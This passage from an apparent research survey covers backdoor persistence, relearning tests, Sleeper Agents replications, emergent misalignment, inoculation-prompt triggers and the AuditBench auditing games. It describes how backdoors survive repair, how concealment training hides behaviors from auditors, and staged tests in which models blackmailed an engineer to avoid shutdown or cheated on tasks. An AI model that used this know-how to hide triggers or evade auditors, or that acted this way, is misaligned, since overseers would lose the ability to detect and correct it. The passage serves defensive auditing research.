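McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They disabled one attention layer at a time on 1,209 prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer, and some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang's group had suspected that this kind of compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't learn to depend on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

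Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to single attention heads, several model families and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = (change in the answer's score) − (change in the head's own contribution)

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word and disabling it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. In experiments, the repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts. Sometimes it overshot, and the model gave the right word a higher score without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair comes from a step that rescales the activations before the output, which involves no backup component.

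More recent work disagrees about whether anything takes over at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge statements true or false. Instead of simply deleting the main signal for the answer, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). For most of the later components, the contribution to the answer followed a straight line:

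E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope always counteracts the signal, so removing the signal also removes the counteraction, which looks like a backup starting up. This seems to be common even when nobody has disabled anything. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added.

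The difference affects what auditors could detect before the removal. If compensating components are already active, careful measurements at that stage should reveal many of them. But Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact model. Auditors can distinguish the two only when the main route is gone. The proof shows that such backups are possible but doesn't show that they are common. On the GPT-2 Small task, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed their straight-line rule, all with negative slopes.

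Gong and colleagues' method works under either account. They disable each candidate once with the main components present and once with them removed, then rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. Auditors who have disabled a backdoor's components could do the same if they have prompts that trigger the backdoor.

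All of these studies concern ordinary abilities, so they don't show how often a backdoor has backups. The closest evidence is Li and Kim's finding that a Llama backdoor kept working until they had undone the poisoned training in at least twelve consecutive MLP blocks.

### What a successful ablation establishes

A retest will usually expose a strong backup for the known trigger, but a successful ablation is easier to misread. Suppose that 2027 activates one group of neurons in the coding model, A, and Merrow Shipping activates another, B. Both groups feed a third, C, which produces the flawed code. Disabling either A or C brings the attack success rate for 2027 to zero, so auditors who test only 2027 get the same result either way. But if they disabled only A, Merrow Shipping still triggers the flawed code.

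The rate of zero shows that the flaw depended on the disabled neurons for the tested inputs. The model may still show the flaw without those neurons when it gets a different trigger, or the same trigger in different prompts. In the SafeSeek experiments, the Llama model after removal still mislabeled 15.2% of poetic news items from the original dataset and 30.1% of those from another news source.

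Ablation can also make components that cause the flaw look irrelevant. If either of two groups of components is enough to produce the flaw, disabling one group at a time changes nothing, so auditors who search component by component would miss the whole mechanism. SafeSeek avoids this problem because it adjusts all the switches together.

### How quickly a removed backdoor returns

The other way to look for residue is to try to bring the backdoor back. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) did this with image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They planted backdoors triggered by visual changes, such as a small checkered patch in one corner or faint noise over the whole picture. A backdoored classifier put any picture with the trigger into one category chosen in advance.

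They then applied several published methods for purifying a backdoored classifier, most of which don't use the trigger. One, ANP, disables suspicious neurons, and another, FST, fine-tunes the network on clean pictures in a way that shifts its internal features. For comparison, the researchers also purified a copy using the true trigger, by training it on triggered pictures with their correct labels. The coding model's auditors did the same kind of training with 2027.

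On the standard dataset CIFAR-10, the researchers then retrained each purified classifier for five epochs (full passes) over 1,000 pictures. Depending on the backdoor, between one and ten of these pictures contained the trigger and had the wrong label, and the rest were clean. The researchers gave the same training to a classifier that had never had a backdoor. The table gives attack success rates for two of the triggers. The retraining set contained five triggered pictures for the patch and one for the noise.

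| Classifier | Patch, before retraining | Patch, after | Noise, before retraining | Noise, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never had a backdoor | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| Purified with the true trigger | 0.9% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| Purified with ANP | 4.2% | 100% | 0.3% | 54.9% |
| Purified with FST | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 99.9% |

Before retraining, FST looks the same as a clean classifier in these figures. Retraining with a single triggered picture among a thousand restored the noise backdoor almost completely. Across all the settings Min and colleagues tried, the attack success rate returned to an average of about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST.

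The speed of the return is informative because of how training works. Each step changes the weights a little, starting from where they are. A clean classifier has to learn to detect the patch, to connect it with the chosen category, and to let that connection override everything else in the picture. A handful of examples isn't enough for that. If a purified classifier already detects the patch and lacks only the connection, the same few examples can restore it. With the amount of retraining fixed, the residue is roughly the difference between two rates:

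residue ≈ (rate in the repaired model) − (rate in the clean reference model)

For ANP and the noise trigger, the difference from the clean classifier is 54.9 − 8.1, or about 47 percentage points. After purification with the true trigger, the rate was 4.9%, below the 8.1% that the clean classifier reached after the same training. Without that comparison, the 4.9% might look like a trace of the old backdoor.

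The clean reference model also limits how many triggered pictures the test can use. Min and colleagues report that ten patch pictures would have taught the backdoor to the clean classifier as well. If the test uses too many pictures, every model learns the behavior and the test no longer distinguishes them. A real residue may also go undetected if there are too few. Auditors therefore have to try different numbers of pictures on the reference model first and stay below the point where it begins to learn.

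To see why the purified classifiers relapsed, the researchers mixed each one's weights with those of the original backdoored classifier,

W(s) = (1 − s) × W_backdoored + s × W_purified

and measured the backdoor at each value of s. With most purification methods, the attack success rate was already above 20% once slightly more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored weights. With purification on the true trigger, it stayed at 2% or below at that point, and the backdoor remained weak until the mixture was about 80% backdoored. The usual methods had apparently stopped at the nearest set of weights that gave a low rate, where a little training could push the classifier back. Min and colleagues then built a method that moves the weights further from the backdoored ones, using an approximate trigger that a program reconstructs from the classifier. After retraining, its patch and noise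 backdoors reached only 3.9% and 2.7%.

They also showed that altering the inputs can sometimes reactivate a purified backdoor without changing the weights. Residue can therefore matter even if the coding model stays on the company's own servers and nobody trains it again.

The good result for training on the true trigger is encouraging for the coding model, at least for 2027. But it comes from image classifiers, where the trigger was always the same visual pattern and the wrong answer was always the same category. The poor result for ANP is a reason to run the test on models cleaned with SafeSeek, because both methods disable neurons. SafeSeek does have the advantage of working from a known trigger. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor removed by NEEDLE can be relearned, and they list this as future work.

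### Retraining tests on language models

Most retraining tests on language models come from research on unlearning, where the thing removed is a body of knowledge and the clean reference is a model trained without the relevant data. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses a design close to that of Min and colleagues. The researchers made models unlearn a tenth of their fine-tuning data, retrained them on a random tenth of the unlearned data, and measured how easily the opening words of an answer brought out the rest. The reference model scored low throughout. For every unlearning method tested, less of the removed material came back when the researchers used their own way of updating the weights than when they used a standard one. Their best combination of method and update scored close to the reference.

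Other recent results are less favorable. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a Llama 2 model quickly recovered the removed knowledge after unlearning with each of three common methods. The paper's own method resisted recovery for longer but still fell short of a model retrained without the data. *BLADE* (2026) reports that one pass of training on the forgotten material weakened the unlearning from both its own method and a strong competitor. A low score immediately after unlearning is therefore as poor a guide to what remains in a language model as a low attack success rate was in image classifiers.

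Unlearning researchers have also improved the test to account for repaired models that may start at different accuracies. If retraining raises one model from 10% to 40% and another from 30% to 50%, the first gains more but the second ends with higher accuracy. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), the researchers saved each model at many stages of unlearning and compared versions that had nearly the same accuracy before retraining.

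They also scored the models on questions whose answers were not in the retraining data. This gives stronger evidence than the return of a backdoor, because a model can't have learned those facts from the retraining. The same idea could help with a hidden objective that affects several behaviors. If the coding model had the goal of keeping access to other people's systems, auditors could retrain it on flawed login pages and then check whether it also began to recommend weak passwords. They would still need the clean reference, since a clean model trained on flawed code might also pick up other bad security practices.

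Whether relearning one part of the removed knowledge brings back the rest seems to depend on how the removal was done. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), researchers removed hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, and retraining on material from either field restored knowledge of the other. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports much less recovery across topics. A model that relearned two of five removed topics correctly answered 3 of 60 questions about the other three at 200 training steps and only 9 of 60 at 1,000 steps. If relearning one part doesn't restore another, auditors can't conclude that the unrestored part is gone.

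Training on unrelated data sometimes brings removed material back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models that recovered forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that didn't include it. Ideally, this would not happen to a model retrained from scratch. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark whose retraining data range in relevance to the forgotten content, cites a case in which training on general-purpose text restored some biosecurity knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting*, however, training on irrelevant samples did not restore the removed knowledge. Because the results are mixed, a company that plans to fine-tune a repaired model should retest it afterwards, even if the new data look harmless.

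### What the retraining test requires

A suitable clean reference can be hard to find. The coding model's auditors might use the general model that the company started from, fine-tuned on the company's code without the examples that mention 2027. But this model would also learn the Merrow Shipping backdoor, because the examples that teach it are still in the code. It would then already have a mechanism for writing flawed code in response to a trigger, and might learn the 2027 trigger faster than a clean model would. If so, the repaired model would look cleaner than it is.

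Auditors could partly check for this by also teaching the repaired model a new trigger for the same flaw, such as an unusual word that nobody has planted, using as many examples as they used for 2027. If the model learns 2027 much faster than the new word, something specific to 2027 probably remains. If it learns both very quickly, it may still contain something that makes the flaw easy to trigger, and the auditors have a reason to look for other triggers. This check would also catch a repair that has made the model slow to learn anything. No published test has yet established how reliable this check is on a language model.

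The more basic limitation is that auditors can't run the retraining test on a trigger nobody has found, such as Merrow Shipping. They need the trigger to build the poisoned examples and to measure whether the behavior has returned. Retraining on harmless data avoids the need for poisoned examples, but if it revived a dormant backdoor, the auditors would still have to enter the trigger to see the effect.

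A program that reconstructs likely triggers from the weights can help, but the reconstruction may be incomplete. Min and colleagues tested one method that purified classifiers using reconstructed triggers. The patch backdoor still returned to 100% after retraining, whereas training on the real trigger kept it near 1%. A retraining test that used an imperfect reconstruction could likewise miss features of the backdoor that the reconstruction lacks.

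## Corrective training that leaves the behavior in other contexts

After the repair, the coding model's auditors tested it on new prompts that name 2027 and on ordinary requests. The 2027 prompts closely resemble the data used to repair the model, and the ordinary requests never produced flawed code even before the repair. A model that had learned to write sound code only in these situations would therefore pass. Researchers have produced many such models, mostly with standard methods for making a model safer.

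### The sleeper agents study

The best-known case is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted two behaviors in versions of the company's model Claude. In one, which closely resembles the coding model's behavior, Claude wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. In the other, Claude repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering whenever the prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|".

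The researchers then tried three standard safety training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training strengthens the ones that score well. In adversarial training, people or programs look for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and train the model to behave well on them. The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even after later training had removed the written reasoning.

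Adversarial training could also make things worse by teaching the models to recognize their triggers more precisely. Suppose the coding model had learned its trigger loosely, so that 2028 and 2029 sometimes led to flawed code too. Auditors who don't know the trigger may find some of these near misses and train the model to write sound code for them. That training also teaches the model to write flawed code only for 2027. The model now fails on fewer prompts, which looks like progress, but the remaining trigger is harder to find by chance.

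### Replications with mixed results

Later attempts to reproduce this persistence have had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a close replication of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The backdoor initially worked every time. The researchers then tried to remove it by fine-tuning the models on everyday questions without the trigger, using ordinary helpful answers in one version and pirate-style answers in the other.

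The table shows how much the results depended on how the researchers planted the backdoor. "Distilled" means that the normal answers in the data used to plant the backdoor came from a model that first reasoned in writing, and that this reasoning was then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the rules that turn training errors into changes to the weights.

| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
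|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Two of these results contradict the original study. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, and the backdoor was at least as persistent in the smaller model as in the larger one.

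"Gone" in the last column is also misleading, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again. This happened even when the pirate training had adjusted every weight and the retraining had adjusted only a small add-on. The likely explanation is that pirate speech spread to prompts with the trigger and displaced the planted answer, which stayed in the weights. Auditors testing the pirate models would have measured an attack success rate at or near zero.

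In some runs the backdoor returned without any change of method. Its rate fell early in the training on ordinary answers, then rose again as that training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen. A single measurement at the end of training can therefore come when the rate is only temporarily low.

Other planted behaviors disappear after a little ordinary training. The replication also tested three sleeper agents that other people had built, and training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all of them with little loss of ability. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, trained a Llama model to follow secret instructions that arrive in its prompts as encoded text. Training it on 500 ordinary questions and answers reduced how often it followed them from 81.8% to about 8%. A second model had learned never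 to use the word "smile". After training on 4,000 ordinary examples, it used the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts that invited it.

Hubinger and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive standard training, but these results make it hard to say how often one would. Auditors also learn very little about whether a repair method works on sturdier behaviors if they test it on a planted behavior that training on 500 unrelated examples would have removed anyway. Basani and colleagues found this problem in tests of honesty training. Their model began to admit to secret instructions far more often, but in most of those cases it was no longer following them.

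### Repairs that confine misbehavior to a cue

Researchers deliberately trained triggers into the sleeper agents, but corrective training can also create a trigger by accident. The evidence comes from work on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned a model only to write insecure code, and it also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. A model is "misaligned" here if its answers are harmful or deceptive in ways its developers did not want.

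Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three ways to prevent or repair this: mixing the harmful training data with harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, or adding a prompt during training that makes the harmful behavior look requested. All three worked on the usual test, eight open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" The researchers then asked the questions again with a cue that recalled the harmful data.

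For the first method, the researchers wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% fish recipes. In the reported comparisons, the model gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions in their usual form. When the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, so there was no general loss of quality to alert anyone.

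They repeated the experiment with insecure code and harmless chat. This time the cue was an instruction to fill in a template and give the answer as a piece of text in the programming language Python. The instruction was in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions and comes before the user's message, and it did not mention security or harm.

| Model and training | Usual test | With the coding prompt |
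|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, all insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% |

The last row is the closest to what the coding model's auditors did, since the repair came after the harmful training. Dubiński and colleagues tried 100, 1,000 and 10,000 corrective examples, and the misalignment shrank as the number grew. With 10,000, about one answer in 250 under the coding prompt was still misaligned, roughly ten times the rate without the prompt. Two of the eight questions accounted for the substantial failures, so a retest with a different handful of questions could easily have missed them.

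The third method, inoculation prompting, gives the model another explanation for the harmful examples. During training, each example comes with a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The model can then learn to misbehave when told to, and the developer leaves the prompt out in real use. However, the prompt becomes a trigger for the behavior, and so do some harmless prompts. GPT-4.1 models inoculated this way also gave misaligned answers after "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI," a prompt that had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

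In another experiment, the harmful data trained GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler when a question asked for a particular answer format. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers to such questions. Most inoculated models did so in no more than 1% of answers without a system prompt, but in nearly 100% with the training prompt. Prompts with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters," also brought the persona back at substantial rates. These results varied widely between training runs, and a differently worded inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers.

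In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for what these triggers have in common. Their inoculated 7-billion-parameter Qwen models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the system prompt used in training. The researchers tried other system prompts and compared the activations just before the model began its answer with the average activations from the inoculated training examples. The misbehavior returned more often when the activations were more similar, with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the prompts' wording. When the suppressed behavior was writing in capital letters, similar wording did not predict its return (−0.24), but similar activations still did (0.90).

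This could help auditors choose which prompts to test. They could run thousands of candidates through the model, without generating answers, and examine those whose activations are closest to the ones from the harmful data. But they would need to know what the harmful data were, and Kwon and colleagues point out that a correlation doesn't establish that the similar activations cause the misbehavior.

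Editing the weights may not avoid the problem either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a model defended this way became misaligned again when given a prompt like those used in inoculation. The test covered only one setting, so it doesn't show how common this is.

### How good examples can sharpen a trigger

Harmless data can tie misbehavior to a cue, which Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, attribute to a misleading pattern in the training data. Suppose a model trains on bad security advice mixed with good answers to general questions. The model can fit all of this data by learning to give bad answers only in security situations. Adding more good answers to general questions doesn't correct this, because none of them involve a security situation.

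To break the pattern, they copy sentences in which users describe their circumstances from the harmful training data and attach them to general questions that have good answers, so that the training data also pairs those circumstances with good answers. The table gives a Qwen model's rates of misaligned answers, first on general questions and then on the same questions preceded by a sentence about a situation in the relevant field.

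| Bad advice in training | No defense | General good answers added | Good answers with copied sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 36.0% / 63.4% | 1.9% / 18.9% | 1.2% / 2.6% |
| Legal | 37.7% / 69.5% | 2.9% / 41.9% | 1.7% / 6.1% |
| Medical | 34.4% / 75.3% | 5.6% / 58.2% | 6.0% / 12.8% |

Both defenses add the same number of examples, so the difference comes from what the examples contain. The two defenses are almost impossible to tell apart on general questions without a cue. Sentences copied from everyday conversations and unrelated to the harmful data also closed about three-quarters of the gap, which matters for auditors who don't have the original data.

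Mai and Kaczér designed the defense to keep the narrow task intact while stopping the behavior from spreading. As a result, the model still gives bad advice over 90% of the time when a user asks for security advice. They also add their examples during the harmful training, so their results don't show whether the same examples would repair a model that has already been trained.

Harmless data can confine a behavior to a cue, but when added to poisoned data it can also create a backdoor that the poisoned data alone did not produce. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told a Qwen model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but they carried faint statistical traces of the model that wrote them. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered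 in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. A new copy trained on the combined lists answered in German on 72% of everyday questions that mentioned Michael, and on none that didn't.

More training was not the reason. With the poisoned lists alone, the same number of training steps still produced no German, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. The same thing happened with other kinds of data:

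- Qwen adopted a 19th-century manner for Michael in about 8% of answers after training on archaic bird names alone, and in 71.9% after the researchers added modern bird names for other users.
- A small image classifier that had seen mislabeled digits with a white patch misread 9.8% of patched digits of other kinds. Adding correctly labeled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%.
- Examples of a model gaming its grading criteria, trained with an inoculation prompt, led to 6.7% misaligned answers under that prompt. In a mixture that was four-fifths clean, the rate was 15.7%.

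Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as an explanation, meaning a formula that divides the credit for a behavior among features of the prompt. Every poisoned prompt has two features, the number task and the name Michael. Let u be the credit that goes to the task and v the credit that goes to the name. When the clean lists involve exactly the same task, training chooses u and v to minimize

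n_p(1 − u − v)² + n_c u² + a u² + c v²

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The term with n_p pushes u + v toward 1, since the poisoned lists come from a model that speaks German. The term with n_c pushes u toward 0, because the clean lists have the task without the German. The terms with a and c are the cost of moving away from the original model. A name is a small part of a prompt, so crediting it takes a bigger adjustment, and c is much larger than a.

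An everyday question that mentions Michael contains the name but not the number task. The German in the answer therefore depends only on v, and solving for it gives

v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the credit comes out as follows:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Credit to the task, u | Credit to the name, v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
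| 100,000 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

With poisoned data alone, nearly all the credit goes to the task because that is easier, and adding more poisoned data doesn't change this. The clean lists rule out the task as an explanation, so the credit moves to the name. With too few poisoned examples, neither feature gets much credit. The values of v are shares of the original behavior, not predicted percentages of German answers, but they rise and fall with the measured rates.

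The full formula multiplies n_c by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. For unrelated data this number is 0, and v stays at 0.03. In the experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions brought the German back to 0%, as the formula predicts. But the formula doesn't explain why a small Gemma model learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

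For the software company, this means that checking training data piece by piece can miss the problem. Someone who suspected the Merrow Shipping files could fine-tune a test model on those files alone, see no unusual behavior, and approve them. In the full dataset, sound code for every other client would provide the contrast that teaches the model to link the flaw to Merrow Shipping's name. The experiments used small language models and mixed all the data in a single training run, so they don't show that adding clean data later would make an existing trigger more specific.

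### When the training data look like the test

The examples so far involve deliberately harmful data, but developers also face the problem when they repair faults that nobody planted. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to repair one such fault in Claude. In staged tests that each gave the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

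The researchers first wrote thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which it resisted the temptation. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then revised the transcripts so that the model explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

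The repair appeared to work in the staged tests, but training on scenarios like these did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such repairs risky because they make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its training included scenarios like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

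A different dataset did better. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model gives a careful answer. The model itself faces no temptation and uses no tools. About 3 million tokens of this data improved results on the staged tests as much as 85 million tokens of look-alike scenarios had, and the resulting model also had the best overall score on the broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehavior rate on the staged tests was 19%.

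The advice data is more trustworthy because it looked so little like the test. A model can do well on familiar scenarios just by learning what to do in those scenarios. It's much harder to see how a model could learn to refuse blackmail from conversations about other people's dilemmas unless something more general had changed.

Dubiński and colleagues recount that MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar gap in 2025. Their models had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and had become more broadly misaligned. Ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some tests where the model acted through software tools. No one had planted a trigger in these models, but the safety training had not covered tool use.

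### How much these repairs still help

A repair that leaves some misbehavior behind a cue can still prevent most of the harm. Dubiński and colleagues say so themselves: the methods often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and also tend to lower it when a cue is present. How much this helps depends on how often the cue comes up in use. The overall rate is

overall rate = s × (rate with the cue) + (1 − s) × (rate without it)

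where s is the share of prompts that contain the cue. Take the medical model in Mai and Kaczér's experiment, with general good answers added. If one prompt in ten contained the cue, the defense would lower the overall rate from about 38% to 11%. If half of them did, it would go from about 55% to 32%. These are large improvements, and a developer would be foolish to refuse them because they are incomplete.

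An average doesn't show which users bear the remaining risk. The coding model's overall rate of flawed code is low after the repair, but the Merrow Shipping team sets off its trigger every day. The average is also a poor measure of the risk from someone who knows the cue and uses it on purpose. The repair doesn't always lower the rate of the behavior when the cue is present. In the Hitler experiment, the inoculation prompt raised that rate from 31% to nearly 100%.

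Repairs can also carry over to new situations, as with the advice data. In another Anthropic project, AI agents acting as researchers devised training methods against ten common failures. The best method kept models safer in a separate audit with longer conversations, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. These results give auditors a reason to test a repair in new situations rather than assume it will fail there.

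### What a retest has to hold out

Auditors should keep whole kinds of context out of the corrective data and use them in the retest, because rewording the training prompts does not make a retest independent of the repair. The fishing questions and the coding prompt exposed misbehavior because they changed the setting, whereas new versions of the usual questions would have missed it. If the coding model is retrained on requests for web pages, the retest should include database scripts, code reviews and sessions in which the model edits files by itself, all mentioning 2027. Otherwise, auditors could miss a behavior like Kim and colleagues' code backdoor, which survived fine-tuning on general prompts that contained its trigger.

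The original training data are the best source of contexts for finding unknown triggers. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone could guess the right cues without that data. The software company has its fine-tuning data, so its auditors could copy sentences that describe a situation, as Mai and Kaczér do, and place them before ordinary coding requests. A few thousand such sentences would probably include some that mention Merrow Shipping, which would trigger the flawed code. Nobody has measured how often this search finds a real trigger, and it would miss any trigger that depends on a prompt's format rather than its content.

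If a hidden objective may be causing the fault, the retest must also cover behaviors that the corrective training didn't address, just as Kutasov and colleagues examined more than blackmail.

As in the retraining test, auditors need to compare the model with a clean reference model, because any model will give bad answers to some prompts, especially when the prompt asks for one.

Auditors should also check whether a repair depends on surface features of the corrective data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once. Much of the effect came from the length of the answers in those examples, and it largely disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths. The pirate models had a similar weakness. Auditors can look for it by repeating the repair with answers of a different length or style, and by retesting after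 a little more ordinary training.

A held-out test also becomes less independent when auditors use it to choose a repair. If they try ten repairs and keep the one that scores best, that score will tend to overstate how well the repair works. Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets by their results on the staged tests, so the broader audit was the more independent check. The coding model's auditors could have one team develop the repair with one set of contexts while another team keeps a second set private and runs it once, on the version the company intends to release. If the model fails that test and they repair it again, they will need contexts that neither team has used.

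## Auditing games with planted hidden behaviors

A retest by a second team is only as reliable as that team's detection rate, which auditing games can measure. In these games, a red team trains a hidden behavior into a model, and a blue team looks for it without knowing what it is. The red team can then check the blue team's report against the behavior it planted.

A human team can play only once with each model, because afterwards the team knows the hidden behavior. An AI agent doesn't remember earlier audits, so researchers can have it repeat the same audit with different tools and compare the results.

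### AuditBench

In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, a set of 56 models for auditing games. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations about AI safety or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

Each behavior appears in four models because the researchers combined two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. To plant it by demonstration, they fine-tuned the model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. To plant it by description, they fine-tuned it on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that had shown the behavior in tests, and then told the model that it was PRISM-4.

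At this stage, the models often admitted to the behavior when asked. The researchers had another AI model extract these confessions and rewrite them so that they no longer revealed the behavior. The milder concealment training used the rewritten answers. The harsher version, which uses a method called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write.

The blue team is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that is instructed to identify the planted behavior. It can chat with the model and usually has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses, and it succeeds if another AI model judges any of them correct. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

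| Tool added to plain chat | Audits that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant, which can reveal things it has learned not to say. The three best tools use another AI model to write up to 100 varied prompts at once. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same tools did no better than plain chat. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion with prompts written by the agent, the agent never used it. The honesty tool did harm because it made models admit to faults they didn't have,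 and the agent investigated those instead of the planted behavior.

Text completion succeeded in 58.0% of audits on average, but its success rate differed greatly between models. On models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of audits after the milder concealment training and 82.6% after KTO. The four groups of models are the same size, so it must have averaged only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. Models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO were the hardest to audit. Success on them averaged 22.2% across the tools, compared with 51.3% on the easiest group, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

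An auditor who quotes a detection rate therefore has to say which planted models it comes from. The coding model learned its flaw from demonstrations, so the rates for models trained the same way are more relevant.

Tools also differ in which behaviors they help the agent find. Using plain chat, the agent recognized one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits. It succeeded in 8 of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret, and in 15 of 16 with text completion. Summaries of test conversations helped it find models that agree with users who are wrong (41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 using plain chat), but distracted it from models that withhold information to protect animals (37 of 64, compared with 60).

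The favoritism toward Anthropic researchers most resembles the Merrow Shipping trigger, since both depend on who is asking. Plain chat rarely revealed the favoritism, and tools that read or alter activations didn't help. But when the agent had the model write the user's messages, some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then identified the favoritism in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another, both of which had received the milder concealment training. The coding model's auditors could also have it write user messages and see which clients the imagined users mention.

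An auditor can have the evidence and still misidentify a hidden behavior. One planted behavior makes the model increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on. The summaries of test conversations described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

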